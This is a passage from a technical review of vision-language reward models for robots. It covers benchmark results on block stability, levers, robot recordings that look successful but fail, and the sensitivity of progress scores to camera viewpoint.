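| JanusVLN | 58.0% | 24.8% | 25.0 | 77.6 |
| DualVLN | 65.3% | 51.5% | 9.0 | 34.0 |

JanusVLN lost more than half of its successes. The agents reached the goal under the permissive rule, so they could evidently interpret many of the directions, but some of that success depended on sliding.

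One bad decision may account for many of the recorded contacts, because an agent that pushes against the same wall for 30 steps can add a contact at each step. A blocked agent also sees different images from then on, which can lead to further mistakes. He and colleagues therefore treat the drop in success as a measure of how much the whole system depends on the contact rule, not as the effect of individual collisions. The strict rule is also unrealistic, because a real robot can sometimes brush past an obstacle.

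The proposed remedy, VeSTA, keeps DualVLN's high-level planner and retrains the part that produces short paths. In the simulator, the program tries candidate paths from the same position under the strict rule. It rewards progress and heavily penalises collisions, clearances below 15 centimetres and lack of progress. A second network, the critic, learns from these results to score candidate paths and picks the best one. The critic is in effect a small reward model for executability, trained on simulated contact instead of captions or elapsed time.

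VeSTA reduced contacts from 34.0 to 12.7 per 100 steps, while the success rate changed little, from 51.5% to 53.6%. Adding only the critic reduced contacts to 14.3, and retraining only the path generator reduced them to 29.7. So DualVLN was already generating many workable paths but often choosing a worse one.

At run time VeSTA uses the same colour images as DualVLN, with no depth or contact sensor. The images must therefore have already contained much of the information needed to avoid the walls, and the original agent had not used it. He and colleagues caution that more hesitant movement could explain part of the reduction.

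Both systems also ran on a four-legged Unitree Go2, with 20 trials in each of three indoor settings. VeSTA reached the goal without touching anything in 41 of the 60 trials, and DualVLN in 33. VeSTA also did better in simulation, but with so few trials the difference on the robot could be due to chance.

### Stacks of blocks

The stability of a stack of blocks is a simple form of load balance. The stack stands if, at every level, the centre of mass of everything above lies over the area that supports it. For solid blocks of one material, the visible shapes and positions are enough to determine whether the stack is stable.

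Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *From Diagnosis to Improvement*, tested VLMs on 888 simulated stacks of two to six objects from the ShapeStacks benchmark. The models saw each stack from several angles and judged whether it would stand. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.641, GPT-4o scored 0.560, and none of the open models reached 0.6. Human experts scored 0.779.

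The models tended to judge tall stacks unstable. To test whether height itself was the reason, Han and colleagues replaced each cube in two-cube stacks with a column of two or three identical cubes. This makes the stack taller without changing how far the upper part overhangs the lower part, so the balance condition stays the same. Most models still became more likely to predict a collapse. Tall things fall over more easily in everyday life, and the models may have learned this from their training data.

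Han and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that small misalignments between blocks were the most serious source of error. Some models also wrote that a stack must be stable because it wasn't moving, although the prompt stated that the image showed a single moment.

Han and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. On stacks similar to those it was trained on, its score rose from 0.522 to 0.771, close to the human experts' score. On flat, two-dimensional towers, it rose from 0.510 to 0.658. On a test in which something pushes the stack, the model stayed at chance, scoring 0.504 before training and 0.509 after.

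### From 0.943 to 0.6

*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, by Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), reports an even larger gap. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-VL-8B on 10,000 rendered images of towers with two to four cubes, in which only the top cube was out of line. The model judged the stability of new towers of the same kind with an accuracy of 0.943, but its accuracy was only 0.6, below the human average, on 100 photographs of real wooden towers. A version trained on correct answers instead of rewards had similar accuracies of 0.969 and 0.59.

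A model that had learned to compare centres of mass with supports should have kept more of its accuracy. A model could also use an easier method on the rendered images, because the camera and cube size never changed. Suppose every cube is 40 pixels wide. The top cube then falls when its centre is more than 20 pixels from the tower's centre line, which is also when its outer edge is more than 40 pixels from that line. A model can get every training image right by checking whether the edge is past 40 pixels. In a photograph where the cubes are 80 pixels wide, a cube shifted by only 10 pixels has its edge at 50 pixels, so the same check wrongly predicts a fall.

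Schulze Buschoff and colleagues found that a probe could easily read a tower's stability from the features of the untrained model. They suspect a shortcut of this kind, in which a few pixels along a horizontal line in the image indicate whether the tower is stable. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence that the model represents balance. Another of their models learned to centre the top cube of a tower almost perfectly, scoring 19.999 out of 20. When the cube started on the floor beside the tower and again had to move sideways to the centre, the same model scored −0.15.

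The drop may have other explanations. Real photographs have different lighting, textures and camera angles, so the model may have learned the right rule but failed to measure the overhang. The model was also compressed, training adjusted only small added components, and each version practised a single task. With 100 photographs, the 95% margin of error on 0.6 is about 0.1. A related model trained to move the top cube later learned to judge stability faster than one without that training, which is some evidence of useful learning.

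A controlled test could separate these explanations by rendering the same towers with larger cubes, then from new angles, and then with wood grain, changing one factor at a time. If accuracy fell when the cubes changed size, the likely cause would be a cue measured in pixels. If it fell only with the wood grain, the problem would be recognition.

### Levers and tipping points

*PhysicsMind* (Mak, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about real and simulated objects. GPT-5 answered 70% of the centre-of-mass questions and 76% of the lever questions correctly, according to the results table (the text gives 70% for levers). GPT-4o scored 37.5% on centre of mass and 55% on levers, and the study puts random guessing at about 25%. Within each question type, scores differ by multiples of about five percentage points, which suggests there were only about 20 questions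 of each type. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models have replaced it.

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) tests late-2026 models on drawings of chain reactions with ramps, dominoes, seesaws and other mechanisms. The model has to predict which of several people will be hit and die. The drawings come in pairs that differ in one quantity by one to three small steps, just enough to change whether one person dies. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw, and a stone counterweight sits on the other arm. The ball tips the seesaw onto the person below when the counterweight is 1.25 grid squares wide, but not when it is 1.5 squares wide. Claude Opus 5.5 got both drawings wrong.

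Ferrara also tested the models with hints. The strongest hints gave the deciding calculation and the quantities it needed but left the arithmetic to the model. The table gives results for 124 of the 854 items, a subset that more of the models completed.

| Model | Correct on the person whose fate changes, unaided | The same, with the calculation | Both drawings fully correct, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
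| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50% | 75% | 0% |

A model that gives the same answer for both drawings scores 50% in the first column. On the full set, the two GPT-6 models did slightly better, scoring 75% on that measure and getting about 40% of pairs fully correct. The best current models can therefore make some of these predictions from a picture, but not reliably.

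The four Claude models that completed the full set gave identical answers to both drawings in 50% to 69% of pairs. A reward model that did this would give a robot no basis for choosing between two counterweights when the choice decides the outcome. The same models were also overconfident: when they put the chance of death at 80% or more, or at 20% or less, they were right only 59% to 63% of the time. Accepting only confident scores would therefore help an engineer very little.

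Misreading the picture explains few of these errors. Ferrara replaced the drawings with exact coordinates in text, and the three models tested this way improved by at most 6 percentage points without hints. A hint about which step mattered helped one of them considerably but changed little for the others. Han and colleagues, using different models and scenes, found that visual mistakes were the main problem. Ferrara's evidence is stronger on this point because it comes from changing the input instead of interpreting the models' explanations.

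The large gains from the written-out calculation are harder to interpret, because some hints supplied facts that a still image can't show, such as a ball's speed on arrival. Part of the gain therefore comes from new information. With the calculation, the Claude models were right on the seesaws at least 84% of the time, but the hint told them how strongly the empty seesaw resists tipping. Ferrara says this can't be read from the picture, although a careful solver might estimate it from the drawn shapes and the densities of stone and wood given in the prompt.

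### Hidden mass

The block towers and seesaws test how well a model uses visible shapes when the materials are known or uniform. Better models or training can reduce errors on these tests, but a photograph may not show how mass is distributed inside an object. Suppose a 10-centimetre cube sits 4 centimetres off-centre on an identical cube. If it is solid wood, its centre of mass is 1 centimetre inside the edge of its support, and it stays up. If a metal weight inside shifts its centre of mass 2 centimetres outwards, it falls. A photograph taken just before someone lets go of the cube looks the same in both cases, so even a model with perfect knowledge of mechanics could not tell from it which cube will fall. Photographs of the closed crate and the table on four feet have the same limitation.

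None of these studies tests a VLM reward on a robot's payload or the load on its feet, so the evidence about load balance is indirect. Qwen3-VL-8B, the base of the larger RoboReward model, scored below chance on DominoBench, but it ran out of space before finishing 43% of its answers. The result is therefore a poor guide to how RoboReward would score a badly loaded robot.

A direct test could use a robot with a scale under each foot, carrying a closed box with a weight inside. The weight's position would change between runs. Comparing the reward model's scores with the scale readings while the robot stood still would show how the model handles hidden mass. Repeating the test with a transparent box would show whether the model uses the weight's position when the camera can see it.

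## Robot recordings in which appearance and outcome differ

Robot recordings test a reward model on the task it was built for. But most available recordings show successes, and a reward that increased only with elapsed time would also do well on those.

### What a clock would score

In a successful demonstration, the arm moves and the task gets closer to completion as time passes. Suppose a robot puts three cups on a shelf, one every 10 seconds. A model that counts the cups on the shelf gives scores of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 at 10, 20 and 30 seconds, and so does a model that only reads a clock. If the third cup instead knocks the other two off the shelf, the first model's score drops while the second's keeps rising. Only this second recording shows the difference between the models.

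Researchers often compute value-order correlation, which checks whether scores rise in frame order, on only the first kind of recording. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for example, excludes failures and recoveries from this calculation and tests them with other measures. In their survey of reward models, Liang and colleagues tested a clock on their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K. The clock used no images and scored each frame by the share of the video that had elapsed. Its correlation was a perfect 1.000, ahead of the best real model, Claude Opus 5.5, at 0.929. But it gives every attempt the same final score, and its score never falls when the robot has a setback.

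One remedy is to play a successful recording forwards and then backwards as a single video. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) averages the correlation over the two halves, counting a falling score as correct in the second. A score that only rises with time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its average of 0 exposes it. But like the rewound videos used in training, the reversed half doesn't show real setbacks, and testing for those requires recordings of real failures.

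### Human-checked grades for whole attempts

Lee and colleagues published RoboRewardBench in January 2026 to test how well models grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. It contains 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. A thousand are policy trials from RoboArena. The others come from successful demonstrations, many of which the team turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short, as they did for RoboReward's training set. A person checked every grade against the video and discarded the examples where the two didn't match.

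The benchmark measures the average difference between a model's grade and the correct one. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common. Of the 22 models, RoboReward's 8-billion-parameter version had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691 and GPT-5 at 0.811. The general-purpose models all date from 2025 or earlier.

Both leaders may have had an advantage on the altered demonstrations. RoboReward trained on failures made by the same method, and GPT-5 mini helped to make and check them. On the RoboArena recordings, GPT-5 mini came fifth. Training the smaller RoboReward model without the artificial failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but barely changed its error on RoboArena (0.806 with them, 0.797 without). Lee and colleagues conclude that the artificial failures help a model to cover more robots and scenes. But the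 model may just be learning to recognise artificial failures, and the benchmark can't rule this out because its natural failures come from only one type of robot.

Accuracy varied greatly between robots and scenes. RoboReward's error was 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but 1.20 on a set of household tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 0.10. Every model had an error of at least 1.0 on recordings of two arms reaching for and unfolding a towel. The model with the best average therefore may not be the best for a particular robot.

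Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh. Lee and colleagues show three of its mistakes:

- A gripper missed the handle of a drawer and slumped to one side. The drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt a 5.
- The robot pulled the same drawer open, and the model gave it a 2.
- The robot had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. In the last frame it was still holding the monkey above the towel, but the model gave it a 5.

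The model's description of the first video included the box, the handle and the label on a can of green beans. In that description, the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. The description of the second video ended with the gripper about to grasp. The descriptions and grades came from separate requests, so the descriptions don't prove how the model graded the videos, but they are consistent with a model that recognises the scene and fills in a typical ending. A person can see the correct outcome in all three videos.

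An average error doesn't show whether a model is too generous or too strict. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) asked models for a verdict of success or failure on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. About three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models' reasoning tended to favour success. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from, whereas RoboReward improved on Qwen3-VL. Fine-tuning on failures evidently doesn't guarantee better judgement of other people's recordings.

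### Three ways to look successful

RRM-Bench-1K, from November 2026, uses only natural failures. Its 1,117 videos show five kinds of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. Many of the videos reuse the same attempt, filmed from a different camera or paired with a narrower instruction, and the published shares imply fewer than 220 separate attempts.

Liang and colleagues' annotators broke each instruction into conditions, such as "this book is on the shelf", and marked when each became true or stopped being true. A program turned these marks into a task-state score over time. The score drops if a placed book falls off the shelf, but credit for completing a required action remains. A second set of labels records whether each camera shows enough to judge the task, which matters for a separate group of videos in which evidence is hidden.

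Three groups of videos, which Liang and colleagues call suites, separate success from something that usually accompanies it:

| Suite | What looks right | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The movement | It has no effect | Wiping a table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Grasping, carrying and releasing | Wrong object, destination or order, or an item left out | Putting a product in the wrong basket |
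| Persistence/Reversal | The robot met the condition | The condition no longer holds | Knocking over a shelf after putting books on it |

The 27 evaluators comprise 19 specialised ones, seven general-purpose VLMs and Jev 1.14, a model that returns probabilities for fixed answers.

### Final scores select whole attempts well

In 28 tasks, some attempts got further than others. Liang and colleagues found that the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete in 85% of these tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for the specialised Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. Final scores also worked as a filter. The top tenth of attempts by Robometer's score were all fully complete, and RoboReward's top tenth were 93% complete, compared with 47% for a random tenth.

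The first two suites contain 34 failed attempts that a model could mistake for successes. Liang and colleagues counted how many of these each model scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. Flora-Rewarder did so for 3%, GPT-6.1 Sol for 6% and Robometer for 9%, but two other specialised models, VLAC-Cut and VLAC-8B, did so for 50% and 72%. The best evaluators therefore rarely make this mistake once the attempt is over.

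Selection is harder when attempts differ only slightly. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of frames from simulated kitchen tasks. Some pairs compared a successful attempt with a failed one from the same starting position, where a gripper misaligned by a millimetre can cause failure. Gemini 3 chose the frame with more progress 54.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The test is somewhat unfair because it also pairs frames from early in the two attempts, before they look different. Even so, a small VLM fine-tuned on successes and failures reached 93.6% accuracy, so the frames contained much information that Gemini 3 hadn't used. A version trained only on successes lost 26% in accuracy on the pairs that included a failure.

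### Moment-by-moment scores follow the look of progress

To test scores during an attempt, Liang and colleagues compared the task state at one-second intervals. In 17,381 cases it had changed, and in 1,702 of those, or 9.8%, it had fallen. They then checked whether each model's score moved the same way. For falls, precision P is the share of reported falls that were real, and recall R is the share of real falls that the model reported. The F1 score combines them:

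$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 10 changes out of 100 are falls, and a model reports 20 falls of which 5 are real, then precision (P) is 0.25, recall (R) is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33. Rising F1 is the same calculation for rises. In the table, "pairs" means the model received two frames at a time and had to choose between better and worse. "Whole video" means it received all the frames in order and gave each a percentage.

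| Model | Rising F1 | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.895 | 0.697 | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs | 0.925 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pairs | 0.913 | 0.287 | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.919 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.829 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
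| Robometer | 0.893 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.410 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| Tossing a coin | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Always answering "rising" | 0.948 | none reported | 0 | 0 |

Always answering "rising" gives the highest rising F1, because nine in ten changes are rises. Falling F1 is more informative, and Robometer's is only slightly better than a coin toss would get. When GPT-6.1 Sol is given a whole video, most of the falls it predicts are real, but it misses three quarters of all real falls. RoboReward's result is very low largely because its scale has only five grades. Its score didn't change in 73% of cases, and the test counts no change as a miss.

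The labelling rules make the task harder than it sounds, because about half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt at a step. The program gives provisional credit while the robot is trying and removes it when the attempt fails, so a fall can occur even if the robot has lost no completed progress. A model that gave no credit for trying would miss these falls even if it interpreted the scene correctly.

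Other results support the view that scores follow the appearance of progress. In 922 cases, the robot completed an action that didn't advance the task. When judging pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 reported a rise 9 to 10 percentage points more often in these cases than when the robot had completed nothing. On attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators usually correlated more closely with elapsed time than with task state, though the typical difference between the two correlations was small, at most 0.05.

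One recording from the first suite shows a robot moving as if to water a plant, but not watering it. Claude Opus 5.5 and five of the other eight evaluators shown kept or raised their scores afterwards. In another recording, the robot knocks over the shelf it has been filling with books. The scores from five of nine evaluators dropped to almost zero, but the score from VLAC-Cut, the specialised model with the best falling F1 in the table, ended higher than it was before the shelf fell.

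### Drops and wrong placements

RRM-Bench-1K also shows that general-purpose VLMs detect drops much more readily than wrong placements. To account for models that report falls constantly, Liang and colleagues compared each model's recall with how often it reported a fall overall. General-purpose VLMs' recall was 10 to 36 percentage points above that rate after a drop or a failed release, but at most 4 points above it after a placement at the wrong destination. VLMs that saw the whole video reported at most 6% of the falls after wrong placements. Robometer's recall on these falls was 19 points above its overall rate, but no specialised model detected more than half of them.

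A falling cup looks like a setback under almost any instruction, so a model can recognise it from the movement alone. A robot that puts a product in the wrong basket grasps, carries and releases it just as in a success, so a model has to compare the basket with the instruction to tell that the score should fall. In one wrong-basket recording, Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full progress. Captions often omit spatial relations such as which basket holds the product. That could explain the weakness, though no experiment here tests it.

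The basket is in plain view, so this is a failure to use visible information, and a force sensor would not help. However, only 54 falls follow a wrong placement, and the 66 that follow the loss of an achieved condition come from just seven attempts. Robometer detected 55% of those 66 falls, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none.

In examples from Robometer's developers, its progress score drops sharply after a spill and stays low when the robot does the wrong task. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which presents a rival method, shows Robometer's score staying high after an attempt has gone off course. A model that detects about a quarter of all falls could plausibly produce both patterns.

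Attempts to repair a mistake are also hard to judge, because a robot correcting an error looks much the same whether or not it succeeds. Liu and colleagues made matching recordings of robots steered by people, each beginning with the same kind of error. In one version the robot continued without correcting the error, in another it corrected it, and in the third it tried and failed. A model passes a repair recording only if its score moves in the right direction during the error, the attempted repair and the outcome. Guessing would succeed one time in eight. On the benchmark's leaderboard, GPT-6.1 Sol scores 90 for following progress and 13 for failure and recovery, where the best model that isn't given an example of the task scores 16. The two columns use different formulas, so the size of the gap means little, but the low recovery scores show that a model can follow progress well and still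 judge repairs poorly.

### Unsafe and careless execution

A robot can also finish a task badly. *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares the outputs of three reward models with people's opinions of real attempts from RoboArena. In RoboArena, an evaluator writes an instruction, runs several unidentified policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, and scores each from 0 to 100. The evaluator also says which of two attempts was better and why, for instance because one had a firmer grasp or the other made unsafe contact.

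The reward models were ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL, with GPT-5 as GVL's VLM. Tian and colleagues added up each model's scores over a video and checked how often the totals put two attempts in the same order as the human scores. Guessing would give 50% agreement. On picking and placing, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools.

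Adding up frame scores can distort the ranking of videos that differ in length. A failed attempt that stays at 0.4 for 100 frames totals 40, while a success that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 in 50 frames totals about 25. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the adding and not from the models' scores for individual frames.

In one recording from Tian and colleagues' own laboratory, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In another recording, a robot poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate, but the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

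Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding video of real failures improved agreement by about 8% on the simplest tasks, where the failures were obvious, such as grabbing the wrong object. For pouring and tool use, GVL also needed an example of how the score should change from moment to moment, which improved agreement by about 10%. These results support their main argument that reward models need more recordings of bad behaviour.

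They also consider the objection that the real problem is missing information, such as force and touch. They answer that people judged the same attempts accurately without them. That is convincing for the lid and the nuts, which anyone can see, but it can't rule out the objection for hidden damage, because the human scores are also the standard of accuracy. If a robot squeezed a part too hard and nobody noticed, the evaluator's high score would count as correct, and so would the model's.

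### What recordings cannot show

RRM-Bench-1K has the same limitation. Its annotators worked from video, and Liang and colleagues excluded effects that no camera could establish. Someone labelling the 80-newton grip on the ceramic part would see an intact part between two fingers and would probably mark it as a success. Good results on these benchmarks are therefore little evidence that a model can judge force or hidden loads.

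Recordings also can't show which cue caused a score. When a robot releases a product over the wrong basket, the gripper opens, the arm withdraws, time passes and the scene looks more like the end of a successful demonstration. Any of these could raise the score, as could the model misidentifying the basket named in the instruction. Comparing the recording with a success doesn't isolate the cause, because the two also differ in the arm's path, the timing and often the position of the objects. To find the cause, a researcher has to change one cue and keep the rest of the recording the same.

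## Changing the camera and hiding the evidence

The camera is the easiest cue to change on its own, because several cameras can film the same execution at once. The robot's movements, the objects and the outcome are then the same in every video.

Whether the score should also stay the same depends on what each view shows. Suppose a robot puts a cup in a drawer and leaves the drawer open. Cameras looking down from the left and right both show the cup inside, so their videos should get the same score. A third camera, low down in front of the drawer, shows only the front panel. The model can't tell from that view whether the cup is inside, so it should report less certainty or abstain from giving a score. A test that counted every change in score as an error would penalise that response.

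### One execution, several cameras

A controlled comparison has four steps:

1. Film each execution with synchronised cameras and label the task state once, using whatever evidence establishes it. The label applies to every video of that execution.
2. Mark whether each camera shows enough to judge the task.
3. Score each video separately, with the same instruction, prompt and frame times.
4. Score one of the videos again without changing anything.

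Let f_A(i) and f_B(i) be the scores of execution i from cameras A and B, and f_A′(i) the repeated score from camera A. Over n executions, the average score change and the noise baseline are

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |f_A(i) - f_B(i)|, \qquad D_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |f_A(i) - f_{A'}(i)|$$

Only the amount by which D exceeds D₀ is evidence that the camera has an effect. D₀ is zero for a model that always returns the same score for the same video, but a generative VLM may give a different answer each time.

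Counting ranking flips, which are pairs of attempts whose order reverses when the camera changes, also helps. Suppose three attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 from camera A, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 from camera B. The average change is 0.2, but no pair flips. If the scores are instead 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 from camera A, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 from camera B, the average change is only about 0.07, but all three pairs flip. A filter that keeps the best attempt would keep the same one from either camera in the first case, but a different one from each camera in the second. A monitor that accepts any score above 0.8 would be affected only in the first case, where the best attempt drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

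In one test, Liang and colleagues gave seven evaluators all the views of 18 clips at once, with one camera in the primary position. They then moved a different camera into that position, without adding or hiding any evidence. The evaluators' judgements of whether progress was rising or falling matched 10 to 49 percentage points less often after the swap than between two identical runs. A score based on several cameras can therefore depend on the order in which an engineer lists them.

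Most of the studies below carry out only part of this protocol.

### Switching the camera on a CLIP reward

A CLIP reward compares the whole image with the instruction, so it can easily depend on the viewpoint. In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, by switching to a random camera every five steps of a successful execution. The reward swung sharply, even though the robot was moving steadily towards its goal. CLIP gives the same embedding for the same image, so random variation in the model can't explain the swings. But the camera changes may not explain all of them either, since the CLIP reward also fluctuated in a separate plot of an ordinary successful execution.

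Zhou and colleagues also plotted the image embeddings of five tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints. The embeddings clustered by viewpoint instead of by task. This suggests that CLIP represents two tasks filmed from the same viewpoint as more alike than one task filmed from different viewpoints. The plot compresses hundreds of dimensions into two, which can exaggerate such clusters.

Their remedy uses 500 rendered images to train two encoders that both start from CLIP. One encoder produces a scene code, meant to hold the state of the robot and the objects, and the other produces a view code, meant to hold the camera position. A decoder then has to reconstruct an image from codes that come from different pictures. For example, it has to draw an open drawer seen from the left, using the scene code from a picture of that drawer taken from the right and the view code from a picture of something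 else taken from the left. This works only if each code carries the right information. Another part of the loss directly penalises any difference between the scene codes of two views m and n of the same scene i:

$$1 - \cos\big(z_i^{(m)},\, z_i^{(n)}\big)$$

After training, the reward uses only the scene encoder. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the camera switching, the new reward stayed steady and followed the robot's progress. They also trained policies on two tasks, computing the reward from each of three camera set-ups, and all the policies reached high success rates.

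The loss pulls the codes of two views together whether or not both views show the outcome. If the robot's arm hides the drawer in one image, the encoder can reduce the loss only by guessing what is behind the arm. Training a reward to be consistent across viewpoints could therefore make it overconfident when something blocks the view, and the switching test can't reveal this problem.

### Two views of the same rollout

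*Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to removing the camera's influence. Its method, DiTaR, compresses short video clips in two stages. In the first stage, a network reconstructs the later part of a clip from a small code and the written instruction. The instruction already supplies the meaning of the task, so the code tends to hold everything else, such as the lighting and viewpoint. In the second stage, the researchers freeze this network, remove the instruction from the decoder's input and train a second code to replace the instruction. The reward uses only this second code.

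Another network learns how the second code normally develops during a task. If e_t is its prediction error at time t, the reward is

$$r_t = e^{-e_t} - e^{-e_{t-4}}$$

The reward is positive when the video has come to fit the learned pattern better than it did four steps earlier.

In ManiSkill, another robot simulator, Li and colleagues rendered the same rollouts from a second camera. The aggregate reward changed by 3.2% for DiTaR and by 18.5% for ReWiND, the progress model trained partly on rewound videos. They also rotated the camera by 4 to 32 degrees. ReWiND's reward changed 3.8 to 10.7 times as much as DiTaR's, and DiTaR's reward changed less in at least 82% of the videos at every angle.

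A constant reward would score perfectly on these tests, so Li and colleagues also shuffled the frames of expert videos. Shuffling should lower the reward because it disrupts the task.

| Change to the video | DiTaR, Meta-World | ReWiND, Meta-World | DiTaR, real robot | ReWiND, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 24.3% | 59.5% | 4.2% | 60.8% |
| Camera turned by 8° | 28.3% | 55.0% | 4.3% | 30.0% |
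| Frames shuffled locally | −22.2% | +0.1% | −3.2% | +0.2% |
| Chunks of video shuffled | −28.9% | −15.9% | −7.0% | +19.1% |

The camera rows give the size of the change without its direction, so they are only roughly comparable with the shuffling rows. DiTaR was clearly steadier than ReWiND, and it responded to local shuffling, which ReWiND hardly did. But on Meta-World, turning the camera by 8 degrees changed DiTaR's reward about as much as putting the frames in the wrong order. This would matter less for a robot with a fixed camera than for one whose camera someone might knock or replace.

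The training data could explain part of DiTaR's advantage. About 95% of its training video came from real robots, filmed by head-mounted and external cameras in many settings, while ReWiND learned from expert videos of the specific tasks. When Li and colleagues replaced the two-stage code with a simpler one, the success rate of policies trained on Meta-World fell from 94.3% to 67.2%. That result shows that the two-stage code helps policies learn, but not that it causes the steadiness across cameras.

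The percentages compare each video's mean reward, so a rise in one part of a video can cancel a fall in another. They also don't measure whether the ranking of a better and a worse attempt would reverse.

### Steady but inaccurate

A score can stay the same from every camera and still be wrong. Let y be the true progress in some state, f_v the score from camera v, and f̄ the average score over V cameras. The mean squared error over the cameras is then

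$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_v (f_v - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{V}\sum_v (f_v - \bar f)^2$$

A viewpoint test without state labels measures only the last term, the spread between cameras. A model that always output 0.5 would have no spread.

Tu and colleagues used state labels to test AnyviewMeter, their adaptation of Robometer. They simulated four tasks and filmed the test executions with 17 cameras. One was a fixed reference camera, and the others formed four groups of four: familiar angles, angles at the edge of the training range, angles far from it, and a narrower field of view. The table gives the average absolute error of the progress score for two of the tasks, using one camera at a time.

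| Task and model | Familiar angles | Edge angles | Far angles | Changed field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackCube, unadapted Robometer | 0.2841 | 0.2859 | 0.2946 | 0.3016 |
| StackCube, fine-tuned on the task | 0.1395 | 0.1528 | 0.1352 | 0.1414 |
| PushCube, unadapted Robometer | 0.2423 | 0.2343 | 0.2624 | 0.2447 |
| PushCube, fine-tuned on the task | 0.0736 | 0.0970 | 0.1633 | 0.0744 |

If true progress were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. On StackCube, unadapted Robometer's error was steady across all groups of cameras but higher than that, at 0.28 to 0.30.

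Fine-tuning on ordinary colour images made the PushCube scores much more accurate, but their accuracy then depended on the camera angle. The error rose from 0.0736 at familiar angles to 0.1633 at far ones. That was still well below the unadapted model's 0.2624, so choosing the model with the steadier error would mean choosing the less accurate one. The narrower field of view made almost no difference on PushCube, and on StackCube the fine-tuned model did no worse at far angles than at familiar ones.

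The table averages over four cameras in each group and over many states, which can hide disagreements about a single state. In a separate check on 30 PickCube executions, unadapted Robometer's scores had a correlation of 0.788 from the best camera and 0.434 when averaged over the best and worst cameras. The scores evidently differed a great deal between cameras.

The cameras in the set also differ in how much they show. At 256 pixels per metre, a cube that moves 10 centimetres across the line of sight shifts by about 26 pixels in the image, but one that moves the same distance at 10 degrees to the line of sight shifts sideways by only about 4. The arm can also block a view entirely, as in one of Tu and colleagues' StackCube examples. Some of the extra error at far angles may therefore come from weaker evidence rather than a failure to recognise the scene from a new angle. Marking whether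 each view shows sufficient evidence would separate these two causes.

Telling the model where the camera is can help it interpret a view. AnyviewMeter uses the camera's measured position and lens settings to calculate the line of sight through each image patch. It describes the line by its direction d and the vector m = c × d, where c is the camera's position, and adds this description to the patch's features. On PickCube with one camera, this lowered the error by 14% to 27% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The spread between cameras within each group also fell, from 0.041–0.057 to 0.034–0.048. The improvement was no larger at unfamiliar angles than at familiar ones.

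### When the camera hides the outcome

When a view hides the outcome, the best possible score depends on what usually happens in videos that look like this one. If the cup ends up in the drawer in 60% of such videos, the single score with the smallest mean squared error is 0.6. A score that drops from 1.0 to 0.6 when the camera moves in front of the drawer is therefore correct. But 0.6 is also the right score for a task that is visibly 60% complete, so a progress score alone can't distinguish a task that is partly done from one that may or may not be finished.

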